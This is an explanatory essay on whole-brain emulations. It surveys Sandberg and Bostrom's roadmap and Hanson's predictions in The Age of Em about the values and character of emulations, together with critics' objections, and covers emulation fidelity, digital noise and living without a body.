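# The values and character of whole-brain emulations

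## What a brain emulation is and what being software makes possible

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that models a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Its makers would scan the brain, rebuild its network of cells in software and run the result on a computer. Popular writers call this "uploading", and the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote much of the literature on the subject, calls the resulting minds "ems". Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but there is already a small literature on what ems would want and be like. The subject has drawn interest because anyone with the file could copy, store or speed up an em, and no human mind has ever lived under those conditions.

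The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In the report's notation, a brain has a state x(t) and a rule f that gives the next state from the current state and input I, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second rule, g, gives the behaviour for each state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with rules F and G simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f when each program state is paired with a brain state.

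Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's behavior exactly asks too much. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences can grow until the program and the brain are doing different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Such an emulation might not do what the original would have done on a given occasion, but it would do something the original could well have done. That is probably enough for questions about values and character, which concern tendencies rather than single acts.

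A chatbot trained on someone's words is not an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe a language model that is trained on a person's diary and learns to imitate the writer's style and opinions. Asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, likewise expect mechanistic models to work better than statistical ones in situations outside the data. This matters here because no diary covers the situations of interest, such as waking up as one of a thousand copies.

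*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) compares emulating a brain to "porting" software. A programmer who knows the language of an old program can move it to a new machine without understanding how it works, but would need that understanding to write a replacement. An emulation would have the memories, loyalties and fears of the person whose brain was scanned, while an artificial intelligence written from scratch would have whatever aims its design and training produced.

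### From brain to program

Emulating a brain takes three stages: scanning, interpretation and simulation. In the most likely version, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another), sorts the cells into types and estimates the model's parameters, such as the strength of each synapse. In the last stage, each small unit gets a rule for updating its state from the signals it receives. The makers connect the units as they were connected in the scanned brain and run the model with a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings. Hanson expects that an emulation without any connection to the world would go mad or attempt suicide, as would one that got details such as the hormonal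 regulation of emotion wrong.

This route destroys the brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two other routes. In one, tiny devices learn the behaviour of neurons one at a time and then take their places. The other is a scan fine enough to record a living brain without harming it, though he saw no technology that would soon make this possible.

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that emulating a brain requires only a database of low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, so no theory of thought is needed. For example, if rhythmic firing across the brain binds separate features into one concept, a correct model of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if the modellers didn't know it mattered.

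The hypothesis depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that at some level between the atom and the whole brain, finer detail no longer affects what happens at higher levels. Similarly, a program that imitates an old computer can ignore the currents in that computer's circuits. They concede that if no such level exists, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. Most participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap placed the level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolites inside cells. Sandberg and Bostrom also acknowledge that, in practice, the people building an emulation would need some understanding of the brain to recognise which data are relevant and to test the result.

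An emulation's character depends partly on how well its makers understand the mind. People who cannot explain a mind cannot easily redesign it, so early emulations would keep their originals' personalities more or less intact. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) therefore allows only a limited set of "tweaks", small deliberate changes that leave an emulation recognisably human. Tom West, a reader commenting on the economist Bryan Caplan's Econlib review of the book, found this implausible. He wrote that anyone able to emulate a brain would surely know enough to suppress its self-awareness. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be removed while the rest kept working. West agreed that this was true today, but argued that the makers would have an endless supply of subjects to experiment on and would learn to manipulate the brain in almost any way. His second argument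 is stronger than his first, but it is unclear how long the makers' ignorance would last.

All of this is a long way off for human brains. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. No team has recorded the individual spikes of all the neurons in any animal's brain. Progress has come in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company joined a model of over 125,000 neurons to a virtual body and plans to emulate a mouse within two years. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper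 Троицкий вариант — Наука, reports that the underlying brain model used measurements of which neurons connect and at how many points, but that another model predicted the type of each synapse and every neuron received the same firing threshold. After more fly demonstrations that September, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, predicts in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, though not the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate, but one of the institute's scientists also worked on the 2025 report, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

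### What software status adds

Whoever controls the hardware could do to an emulation what people already do to other programs. Six of these operations would most affect what emulations are like. The examples follow Hanson's book and earlier article, except for arithmetic and illustrations.

- Copying: a firm trains one emulation as a contract lawyer and then runs a thousand more who already know the work.
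- Saving and restoring: a computer stores an emulation's state every five minutes, and after an accident restarts it from the last saved state with only those minutes missing.
- Running faster or slower: at 1,000 times human speed an emulation lives through 1,000 years of subjective time (time as it experiences it) in one calendar year; at a thousandth of human speed, the calendar year goes by in what feels like nine hours.
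- Deletion: a copy starts in the morning, does one task and ends when the task is done. Hanson's word for such a copy is a "spur".
- Editing: a programmer alters how the model's neurons respond to a chemical messenger, with an effect like that of a drug.
- Life without a biological body: an emulation works in a virtual office, or in a robot body seven millimetres tall that moves about 260 times faster than a human one.

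Some of these abilities do more in combination. Saved states make editing far more powerful, because an experimenter who dislikes the result of a change can go back to the identical starting point and try another, which no psychologist has been able to do with a human subject. Training one emulation and then copying it can produce any number of workers from a single education. Copies are identical only at the moment of copying, because each then has its own experiences. An emulation copied at many different times would leave behind what the 1994 article calls a zoo of more and less similar minds.

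Hanson estimates that hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to an emulation's speed, from at least a million times slower than the human rate to at least a million times faster. Within that range, a faster emulation costs more per calendar hour but about the same per hour of subjective time.

The list describes what someone could do to an emulation, but not who would have the right to do it. An emulation that can veto copies of itself is in a very different position from one whose owner controls the file. Hanson expects most emulations to fear the theft of their minds, since a stolen copy could be secretly tortured or enslaved. Predictions about how emulations would respond to copying or deletion therefore often depend on stated or unstated assumptions about the law.

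### Values, character and the question of consciousness

"Values" here means what a mind wants. Hanson uses the word for "all preferences, desires, moral convictions, etc." This broad definition is useful because a taste for leisure and a belief in equality could both change under the pressures of an emulation's life. "Character" means a mind's stable dispositions, such as how patient, anxious, sociable, and honest it is. Hanson means something similar when he writes in *The Age of Em* that an emulation has the same "mental habits and styles" as the human it emulates.

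An emulation's values and character can change independently. Suppose the scanned person is a cautious and diligent accountant who wants above all to provide for her children. Her emulation would start out the same, but after a subjective century among copies of herself, it might lose that wish and still be as cautious as before. Competition could also affect either one. Hanson expects it to favour emulations that do not much mind the ending of a short-lived copy, which is a matter of values, and conscientious ones, which is a matter of character.

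Predictions of this kind are about what an emulation would choose, say, work for or refuse, so they can be made before philosophers agree on whether a program can be conscious. Hanson points out that an emulation of someone who feels must at least act as if it feels, or it would not be acting like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly hold that an emulation able to take over a person's social role, such as a job, requires no strong metaphysical assumption. Stronger assumptions are needed only for the further claims that the emulation has experiences and that it is the same person as the original.

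Chalmers explains why a system's behavior and its consciousness are separate issues. An observer who knew a system's complete physical structure might know everything about what it does and still not know what, if anything, it is like to be that system. In his thought experiment, tiny devices replace a brain's neurons one by one, each doing exactly the job of the neuron it replaces, and the person keeps claiming to be conscious at every stage. Chalmers thinks it most plausible that the claim stays true throughout. Someone who holds that consciousness is essentially biological would expect the person to say the same words, but believes the claim would be false by the end.

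Beliefs about consciousness affect behaviour. Whether an emulation thinks of its copy as "me" would shape how it treats the copy, and whether humans think emulations feel would shape the laws emulations live under. Hanson thinks many people would believe that emulations feel, and Chalmers expects that dealing with partly uploaded friends and relatives would persuade most of the rest. A forecaster can treat these beliefs as psychological facts without deciding whether they are true.

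In his June 2016 Econlib review, Caplan complains that Hanson "only pretends to dodge philosophy of mind" and has built the whole book on the tacit view that emulations are as human as anyone else. He notes that the book has very little about the lives of biological humans in the same period, and says an agnostic author would have divided the pages evenly between them and emulations. He also objects that Hanson calls emulations the reader's "descendants", a word that Caplan, and he believes almost everyone, would reserve for biological people.

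This is a fair criticism of the book's vocabulary and choice of subject, both of which imply that emulations matter. It weakens the predictions less, because an author convinced that emulations felt nothing could ask how they would behave and reach the same answers. But judging whether their world would be a good one requires a position on whether they feel anything. Observing them wouldn't settle this, because a billion contented workers and a billion unfeeling programs that report contentment would look the same from outside.

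### A short history

Brain emulation was already familiar from science fiction when Hanson argued, in a 1994 article in the magazine *Extropy*, that cheap copying would drive down wages and make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Nick Bostrom took up the evolutionary worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He warned that competition among uploads might weed out much of what makes life worth living, and that preventing this might take a singleton, his term for a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world. The roadmap he wrote with Anders Sandberg followed in 2008. It grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop that Hanson attended, and it covered feasibility, deliberately leaving social and ethical questions aside. Carl Shulman returned to those questions in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers the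 prospect that related copies would form groups whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) applies standard findings from economics and other sciences to a single detailed scenario. By then Hanson was a research associate at the institute that had published the roadmap. These writers knew one another's work well, so where they agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

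## How writers on the subject work out what emulations would be like

Nobody can interview an emulation, so every claim about what one would want is an inference. Hanson's *The Age of Em* contains by far the most of these inferences, and the debate about method is mostly about that book. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, Hanson compares his work to economic history, where historians use theory to fill the gaps between a vanished society's surviving documents and artefacts. Hanson has no such evidence, so he starts from a set of assumptions and relies on theory for nearly everything else. One drawback, he says in *Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that a futurist cannot check results against next week's data, the way someone studying an ordinary subject with statistics often can.

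### From assumptions to a typical emulation

Hanson begins by assuming that ems are cheap to make, and that whoever runs them can copy them and change their speed but cannot alter them much. He then asks who would make copies and why. In his scenario, firms do it for money, so they look for people whose copies customers would pay the most to rent. Next he applies supply and demand, assuming little regulation, and concludes that wages would fall to roughly the cost of the hardware. Once he has inferred what work ems would do and on what terms, he looks up what researchers have found about present-day humans in similar conditions and expects the same of ems. The typical em is the kind with the most copies, and it may be very unlike the typical human.

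Predictions about ems can come quite directly from research on humans. *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a passage in which Hanson starts from studies of mental fatigue. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so people need to spend roughly a tenth of the workday on breaks, with no more than an hour or two between them. Hanson concludes that many em tasks would take about an hour and that many spurs, the copies that exist for one short task, would last about that long. When he knows of a human habit but not the reason for it, he assumes that it will continue. For example, he expects ems to swear because people swear today.

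Hanson gathers the results into one consistent scenario. When he must choose a number or a condition, he picks either the most likely one or one simple enough to support further analysis. He skips the transition and describes the settled economy that follows, because economic theory describes settled markets better than unsettled ones.

In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says he looks for what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it", a rule that affects all the predictions about values. He does this because people can't usefully discuss how to steer the future until they know where it would go by itself. But voters and governments would probably try to avoid many of the outcomes he describes. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said he was not predicting an absence of regulation or of concentrated power. He used the unregulated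 market as a reference point because economists predict it best.

Bostrom and Shulman also reason from copying and competition, but they don't take the reasoning nearly as far. They don't work out details such as how ems would swear or spend their days.

### One inference, link by link

Hanson predicts that ems would tend to be conscientious, agreeable, extraverted, calm, married and religious, and to rise early, because these traits are associated with productivity. The inference about conscientiousness has five steps.

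| Link | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| An em has the temperament of the person whose brain it models. | The emulation is faithful, and nobody alters it much. |
| Whoever controls copying makes more copies of the ems that earn more. | They want profit, and the law lets them pursue it. |
| The ems that earn more are the more productive workers. | Markets are competitive, and enough productive people agree to a scan and to copying. |
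| Productive workers tend to be conscientious. | A pattern among today's workers also holds among the very best workers and in em jobs. |
| Most working ems are therefore conscientious. | Long lives among copies do not wear the trait away. |

Only the fourth link rests directly on measurements, and those come mostly from ordinary workers. Hanson expects copies of about 1,000 people to earn most of the wages. If firms could pick the 1,000 most productive of seven billion people, everyone they chose would be at least five standard deviations above average in productivity (a standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies). When two traits follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, people who are z standard deviations above average on one are, on average, r × z standard deviations above average on the other. If the correlation between productivity and conscientiousness were only 0.2,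 the chosen people would average about one standard deviation above the mean in conscientiousness, higher than about 84% of people today. Roughly one in seven of them would still be less conscientious than average.

Strong selection can turn a weak correlation into a large difference between populations if the correlation still holds among very unusual people, on whom researchers have hardly any data. Predictions about marriage are less certain than predictions about conscientiousness, because conscientiousness is a feature of the brain that the program copies, whereas a marriage also depends on a spouse and a way of life that might not carry over.

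Caplan disputes Hanson's account of who would be copied. On Econlib he argues that firms would copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong. Hanson replied that most of his predictions would hold even if Caplan were right, and challenged him to check five random pages. The first page in Caplan's test, which he posted as *Hanson's Predictions*, is about why an em economy would grow faster than today's. That argument depends on fierce competition and could hold even if firms copied different people. Predictions about temperament are much more vulnerable to Caplan's objection because they depend directly on whose brains the firms use.

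### Why the scenario's minds are copied but barely altered

In his 2012 talk, Hanson treats an em as a "big opaque black box" that its users can either run or not run. They cannot take out the part that handles music, join parts of two people's brains or merge two copies that have diverged. He accepts that all of this might become possible later and limits his analysis to an earlier era.

The restriction reflects how little the makers would understand about brains, but it also makes prediction possible, because research on humans applies to ems only as long as ems have human minds. If engineers could rebuild an em's motives, research on today's lawyers would be little help in predicting what emulated ones would be like, and the fourth link in the table would fail. Hanson told Fitch that theorists usually make simplifying assumptions of this kind, and compared doing so to looking for lost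 keys under the lamppost. That is a sensible way to begin, but it means that the humanness of Hanson's ems is largely an assumption rather than a finding.

The assumption leaves out merged minds, minds built from parts of several people, minds with new motives, and whatever a long series of small changes might add up to. According to *Book review: The Age of Em*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hanson allows for tweaks that at most double an em's IQ before the gains run out, and gives "somewhat plausible" reasons why this would hardly affect his conclusions. The reviewer doubts that many sceptics will accept those reasons. He adds that someone might emulate a bonobo and tweak it to be more intelligent than a human, which would require only a small change to Hanson's assumptions.

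Competition might shorten the period in which the assumption holds. A commenter on Hanson's blog pointed out that any firm would prefer an em that did the same work with 10% less computing. Whoever developed such an em could license it to a whole industry, so research into altering minds would be profitable and many people would do it. Hanson's scenario combines intense competition with slow progress in editing minds, and the two may not be compatible. Partly for this reason, Alexander thinks the minds in the scenario are too human.

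### Whether emulations would arrive first

The scenario also depends on ems being the best available substitute for human workers. If another kind of AI did the same jobs for less, firms would have no reason to make a million copies of a conscientious lawyer, and the job market would have little influence on what ems were like. Hanson therefore assumes that emulation arrives while other AI is less than halfway to human-level ability.

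Hanson bases his estimate for AI on informal conversations with experienced researchers, who typically said their own fields had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in twenty years. At that pace, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total (Alexander reports Hanson's conclusion as at least 400). Hanson expects emulation sooner, in about a century. Surveys of AI researchers had generally put human-level AI within 50 years, but he distrusts them. According to AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, this is partly because researchers' answers change with the wording of the question and partly because the AI boom of the time looked to him like earlier booms.

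Alexander accuses Hanson of a double standard. Hanson dismisses surveys of hundreds of AI researchers as unreliable, yet he relies on a few hopeful futurists for the date of emulation and does not appear to have asked any neuroscientists. Alexander adds that engineers have usually built a working machine long before anyone could copy the biological version. For example, the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings, and car makers did not need artificial muscle.

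In 2026 the premise looks much weaker than it did when the book came out. AI programs that aren't copied from anyone's brain already do a good deal of paid mental work, while nobody has emulated even a mouse. Hanson later argued that it matters less than it seems which comes first. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he says that ems would run on the same fast hardware as other software, would soon cost much less than human workers and would take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost to computers. He thinks the book would still be "pretty relevant" if ems earned only 10% of world income. This defence requires AI to improve gradually across many separate tasks, and he calls the idea that one team might suddenly build a system better at almost everything "pretty crazy". In another post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects AI to dominate the economy but is less definite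 about whether it will take the form of emulations or something more alien. He was still presenting the em scenario at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026. Even if his later defence succeeds, it makes the character of ems harder to predict, because ems who did only the jobs that other AI did badly would need traits suited to those jobs, and nobody knows which jobs they would be.

### How much confidence the method deserves

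In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson expects the book's analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% when the chance that they fail is taken into account. According to Fitch, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand.

If the analysis were useless whenever the key assumptions failed, the 30% and 10% figures would imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold. When Hanson later quotes the same passage, the second figure is 5%, which would make the chance one in six. The two figures may come from different editions. In that later post he raises his unconditional estimate to 80%, but for a different claim, that the book will be a useful guide to some period after ems become as cheap as the median human worker. This claim is hard to test because he leaves the deadline for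 that period and the share of world income that ems must earn as unspecified variables, D and X.

Alexander grants that none of this is overconfident as stated, but the amount of detail bothers him, including two pages on the swear words of the far future. He also thinks the record of past forecasts is worse than Hanson suggests. Hanson cites a study of a thousand technology forecasts that did significantly better than chance, and a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener whose forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% accurate. Alexander replies that most of these forecasts covered only the next 10 to 30 years and were simple numerical estimates, whereas Hanson describes an entire society.

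The only example of comparable scope is a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander counts 28 predictions and judges only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins predicted telephone calls to anywhere in the world, but also strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X and Q. According to Alexander, he did best when he predicted that people would have technologies slightly beyond those of his day, and badly when he assumed that society would get rid of whatever was inefficient, such as the three letters. Hanson makes a similar assumption when he expects competition to push ems towards the most efficient institutions, including the prediction markets he has promoted for decades.

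Eight out of 28 is 29%, almost exactly the share Hanson claims for his own analysis if its assumptions hold. The count therefore doesn't show that his stated confidence is too high, though "somewhat correct" and "usefully informed" are both loose standards. It does suggest that a reader who believes most of the book's predictions is more confident than Hanson is. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson does not discuss Watkins. He claims expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change, and less on how likely that is.

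Detail reduces confidence most when the steps form a chain. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten steps it is about 11%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, so 33% is only the chance that this argument works. The steps may also be related. A world that lets firms copy people for profit probably also has competitive markets, so the chance that both assumptions hold is higher than the product of their separate probabilities.

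Hanson's best defence, which he gave to Fitch, is that he almost never combines several details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject some of them, or assume the opposite, and most of the book still holds. He includes so many details to keep his own thinking practical, citing psychological research suggesting that people who think about a subject abstractly are more prone to wishful thinking. But he worries that vivid detail can persuade readers of a scenario without giving them any evidence for it.

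His defence works well for swearing, since no other prediction depends on it. It works less well for temperament, which requires every link in the table. Predictions that don't depend on one another can also rely on the same assumptions. Suppose 100 predictions all need the same two assumptions, and each also needs one of its own, with every assumption 80% likely to hold. On average, about 51 of the arguments would succeed. But there is a 64% chance that both shared assumptions hold, in which case about 80 succeed, and a 36% chance that at least one fails, in which case all 100 arguments fail.

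### Three grades of confidence

Some predictions rest on more assumptions than others, so it makes sense to sort them by their assumptions. Hanson did something like this in 2012. Some of his conclusions, such as larger organisations, depended only on the future being big and rich. Others depended on robots of any kind that people could copy, and the rest depended on emulations in particular. Predictions about the values and character of emulations can be sorted similarly into three grades: entailed, robust and scenario-dependent.

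Some traits follow from the definition of an emulation. For example, a newly started emulation would remember the scanned person's life, because a program without those memories would not behave as that person would. Hanson told Fitch that someone might even have to convince the emulation that it was one, since as far as it could remember, it had been human the day before.

A prediction about ems' traits is robust if it rests only on weak assumptions. For example, ems who don't mind being copied would probably outnumber ems who hate the idea. This assumes only that people differ in how they feel about copying, that those feelings last, and that ems have some say in whether they are copied. Those who agreed would then leave more copies than those who refused, whether wages were high or low.

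A scenario-dependent trait appears only under a particular economy or legal order. Hanson expects ems to be workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. That would happen only if wages were close to the cost of the hardware, other ems were willing to work equally long hours, and no government or group of ems limited hours or the number of copies. If a law kept ems scarce and well paid, emulations of the same people might work only six hours a day.

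## What an emulation keeps from the scanned brain

One short argument yields most of the traits that follow from the definition of an emulation:

1. A person's desires and dispositions depend on the lasting structure of the brain, including its chemistry.
2. A faithful emulation responds to its inputs as that structure would.
3. The emulation therefore starts with the person's desires and dispositions.

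In John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that ems inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and keep them "even when those desires are no longer functional". (Spaghetti code is a program so tangled that it is hard to change any one part.) An em in a virtual office doesn't need food, but it starts with the scanned person's appetite. It may want sex that cannot lead to children, fear heights that cannot kill it and care about its rank among colleagues. In 1994 Hanson thought the wish for children might be the hardest value to change. He also thought the early technology would probably be unable to create a baby's brain or model a child's development, so many ems would want children they couldn't have.

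### Where desires come from

A scan of a preserved brain records its structure but not its electrical activity. The lasting structure seems to be enough to preserve a person's character. Sandberg and Bostrom point to patients who wake from comas, and to people who survive near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity has temporarily stopped. These people recover their abilities and remain themselves. The em would probably forget the period just before the scan, because the brain holds some recent information only in patterns of firing and short-lived chemical changes. By the same reasoning, the em might lose a bad mood from the day of the scan but would keep a long-standing grudge.

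An emulation would need more than a map of the brain's wiring. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, affect mood, learning and perception, so two people with very similar wiring might still differ in how easily they become anxious. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation's makers would probably have to model all neuromodulators, including some that nobody has discovered yet.

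Some desires also need a signal from the body. People feel hungry or thirsty when the body's chemistry acts on the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. The scan would capture the hypothalamus but not the stomach, so the makers would have to supply the stomach's signals and could choose ones that always mean "fed". The em would then keep the capacity for hunger without ever feeling hungry. This is how Hanson can expect ems to have human desires yet "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain" (*The Age of Em*, quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*).

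In a passage that Caplan disputes on Econlib, Hanson includes exhaustion among the things that ems need not suffer. This can only be true of tired muscles, because his forecast of how often ems would take breaks assumes that they inherit mental fatigue. The desire for status would also be hard to suppress by adjusting the body model, because other people's words and actions trigger it.

### How faithful the copy has to be

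An emulation can be more or less faithful to the scanned brain, and the roadmap lists several levels of success. The lowest levels are databases about a brain rather than working emulations. The table covers the other levels, and its last column applies them to values and character.

| Level | The roadmap's criterion | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Functional | The model shows basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking. | No character at all |
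| 4. Species-generic | It shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn. | Drives that humans share, such as fear and attachment, but no particular person's loyalties |
| 5. Individual | Its activity is more like the original brain's than any other brain's, and it keeps most memories and skills. | Much of one person's temperament, tastes and loyalties |
| 6a. Social role-fit | It can fill a social role, such as a job. At the limit, people who knew the original cannot tell the two apart. | Traits that show in the role, or at the limit everything that acquaintances would notice |
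| 6b. Mind | It has conscious experiences of the same kind as the original. | The feelings that go with the traits |
| 6c. Personal identity | It is a continuation of the original person. | A reason for the original to care what happens to it |

The test for an individual emulation is weaker than it looks, because a colder, more irritable version of someone could still be more like her than like anyone else. The social test is weaker still when the role is a job. An employer could confirm that the cautious accountant's emulation does the accounts as well as she did without finding out whether it still wants to provide for her children. When Luke Muehlhauser interviewed the neuroscientist Randal Koene in 2014, he used "whole-brain emulation" to mean level 6a, which let him set consciousness aside. For questions about values, though, the role matters, because a spouse would notice much more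 than a client would.

At the 2007 workshop, John Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to one brain required at least a model of spiking neurons, and that a full account would probably also need the chemistry inside the cells. Others thought the minimum also included the electrical properties of each cell's membrane.

An emulation might also be faithful for only a short time. Sandberg and Bostrom note that makers could ignore the growth of new neurons if the emulation needed to be accurate for only a few days. In a living brain, some connections between neurons change within hours or days, and the branches that carry them grow and shrink over months. An emulation without these changes might have the right character at first but be unable to learn or mature as the person would have. Any prediction about how experience would change emulations assumes that their makers have reproduced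 these processes.

### Emulations that are nearly right

Hanson calls brain models that are not quite good enough "proto-uploads". He warns, without offering evidence, that hormonal errors would drive them to madness or suicide. Such errors could plausibly be especially harmful. Small random errors in millions of separate synapses may partly cancel out, but an error in how neurons respond to a hormone affects all the cells that respond to it, in the same direction and all the time, like a permanently wrong dose of a powerful drug.

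Hanson is more optimistic about small errors because he thinks brain states are stable under small disturbances. Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious, citing an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decision about what it sensed. These views are compatible, since one neuron might tip a close decision without changing the overall tendency across thousands of decisions.

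Makers would certainly notice an em that went mad and would correct the model, but they might miss an em that was slightly less affectionate than the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest running the most detailed model available as a "gold standard" and seeing how far a simpler one can depart from it before the effects become noticeable. But a firm would test mainly how well the em works, so the errors it missed would probably be in traits that matter little to the job, such as tenderness towards family, which are a large part of what someone values.

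### Noise and digital computers

In *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Corry Shores (2011) doubts that a digital program could fully copy a person. Many quantities in the brain, such as the interval between two nerve impulses, vary continuously, but a digital program has to round each one to the nearest value it can store. Shores suggests that if an audiophile prefers analogue recordings, for example, a digital copy of her brain might not share her taste.

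Sandberg and Bostrom reply that rounding error makes no difference once it is smaller than the noise already in the brain. If a program uses M bits to store a signal, the ratio of signal to rounding error is about 20 log₁₀(2ᴹ) decibels, or roughly 6 decibels per bit. Electrical recordings from the brain typically show fluctuations of millivolts over background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of roughly 100 to 1, or 40 decibels. Matching that ratio takes seven bits, and ordinary programs use 32 or 64.

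An emulation only has to keep the details that affect behaviour, and this applies to the audiophile too. If the difference between two recordings changes her nerve signals by more than the noise does, a good model will include the change. If it doesn't, her brain cannot reliably detect the difference.

Shores makes what he calls an "argument for noise". He cites research in which analogue noise helped neural networks learn by letting them try new connection strengths, and suggests that digitally simulated noise might not do this as well. He also thinks the brain's noise may be what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild" randomness. In wild randomness, extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve, and each disturbance influences later ones.

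Sandberg and Bostrom accept that randomness may matter, and would add it with a random-number generator or a physical source of noise. They also accept that the exact mix of slow and fast fluctuations may matter. Modellers would then have more to measure, but programs can already produce noise with the long-lasting correlations that Shores describes. The roadmap informally rates it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need analogue computing or true randomness.

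Shores also argues that wild noise could make the copy diverge so far from the original that it becomes a different person. He compares this to copying a slot machine, where a faithful copy has the same odds but pays out at different times. The comparison supports the inheritance argument, because character is more like the odds than the payouts. If the original could live the same year twice, noise would make the two years differ too, so this kind of divergence isn't a fault in the copy.

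### Living without the original body

The roadmap assumes makers need to model the brain but only parts of the body. It distinguishes an "adequate" body, which gives the emulation enough information to function and act, from a "convincing" one, which feels almost or exactly like the original. It makes the same distinction for surroundings. Video game graphics and sound might be adequate for testing, but Sandberg and Bostrom think a person would probably find such surroundings confining or lacking in sensation. They suggest convincing surroundings might be necessary for long-term mental well-being.

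A convincing simulated body would need to provide much more than sight and hearing. The program would have to calculate the forces on the skin, perhaps a thousand times a second, and signal where each limb is and whether the body is balanced. Flavour would be particularly difficult to simulate, because it depends on taste, smell and texture together. Pain would come from simulated receptors that respond to excessive force or heat, though the makers might leave out the ache of inflammation. Even with a good model of the body, a new emulation might need time to learn to use it.

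The details of an emulation's surroundings would not have to be perfect. People accept changes of 20% in an object's length when they are not paying attention to it, and of 3% when they are. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that convincing surroundings would take only a tiny fraction of the computing that the brain needs, so saving computing power would be a poor reason to give an emulation a bleak world. Hanson suggested in 1994 that even crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for an upload to find life worth living and to do work such as mathematics or writing novels.

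The closest human evidence comes from people with locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem. The condition paralyses the limbs and face and takes away speech, but leaves consciousness, hearing and vertical eye movements (Hordila, García-Bravo and colleagues, 2024, *Locked-in syndrome*). Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to answer a questionnaire. Of the 91 who replied, 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse. These 65 had lived with the condition for a median of eight years. They rated their well-being from −5, the worst period of their lives, to +5, the best period before the illness. Forty-seven (72%) gave zero or above, with a median of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

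The happier patients had typically been locked in for longer, had less anxiety and had recovered some speech. Bruno and colleagues suggest that they may have changed their needs and values to suit their new lives, while the unhappy patients could not give up their old ones. If so, an emulation without a good body might start with the person's desires and have to give some of them up to be content. But unhappy patients may have died sooner, which would also make those who had been locked in for longer happier on average.

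These figures probably make the condition look better than it is. Patients in more pain were less likely to give complete answers, and many patients relied on a carer to communicate their answers. If everyone without complete answers was unhappy, only 28% of the 168 were happy. Only about half of those who called themselves happy wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

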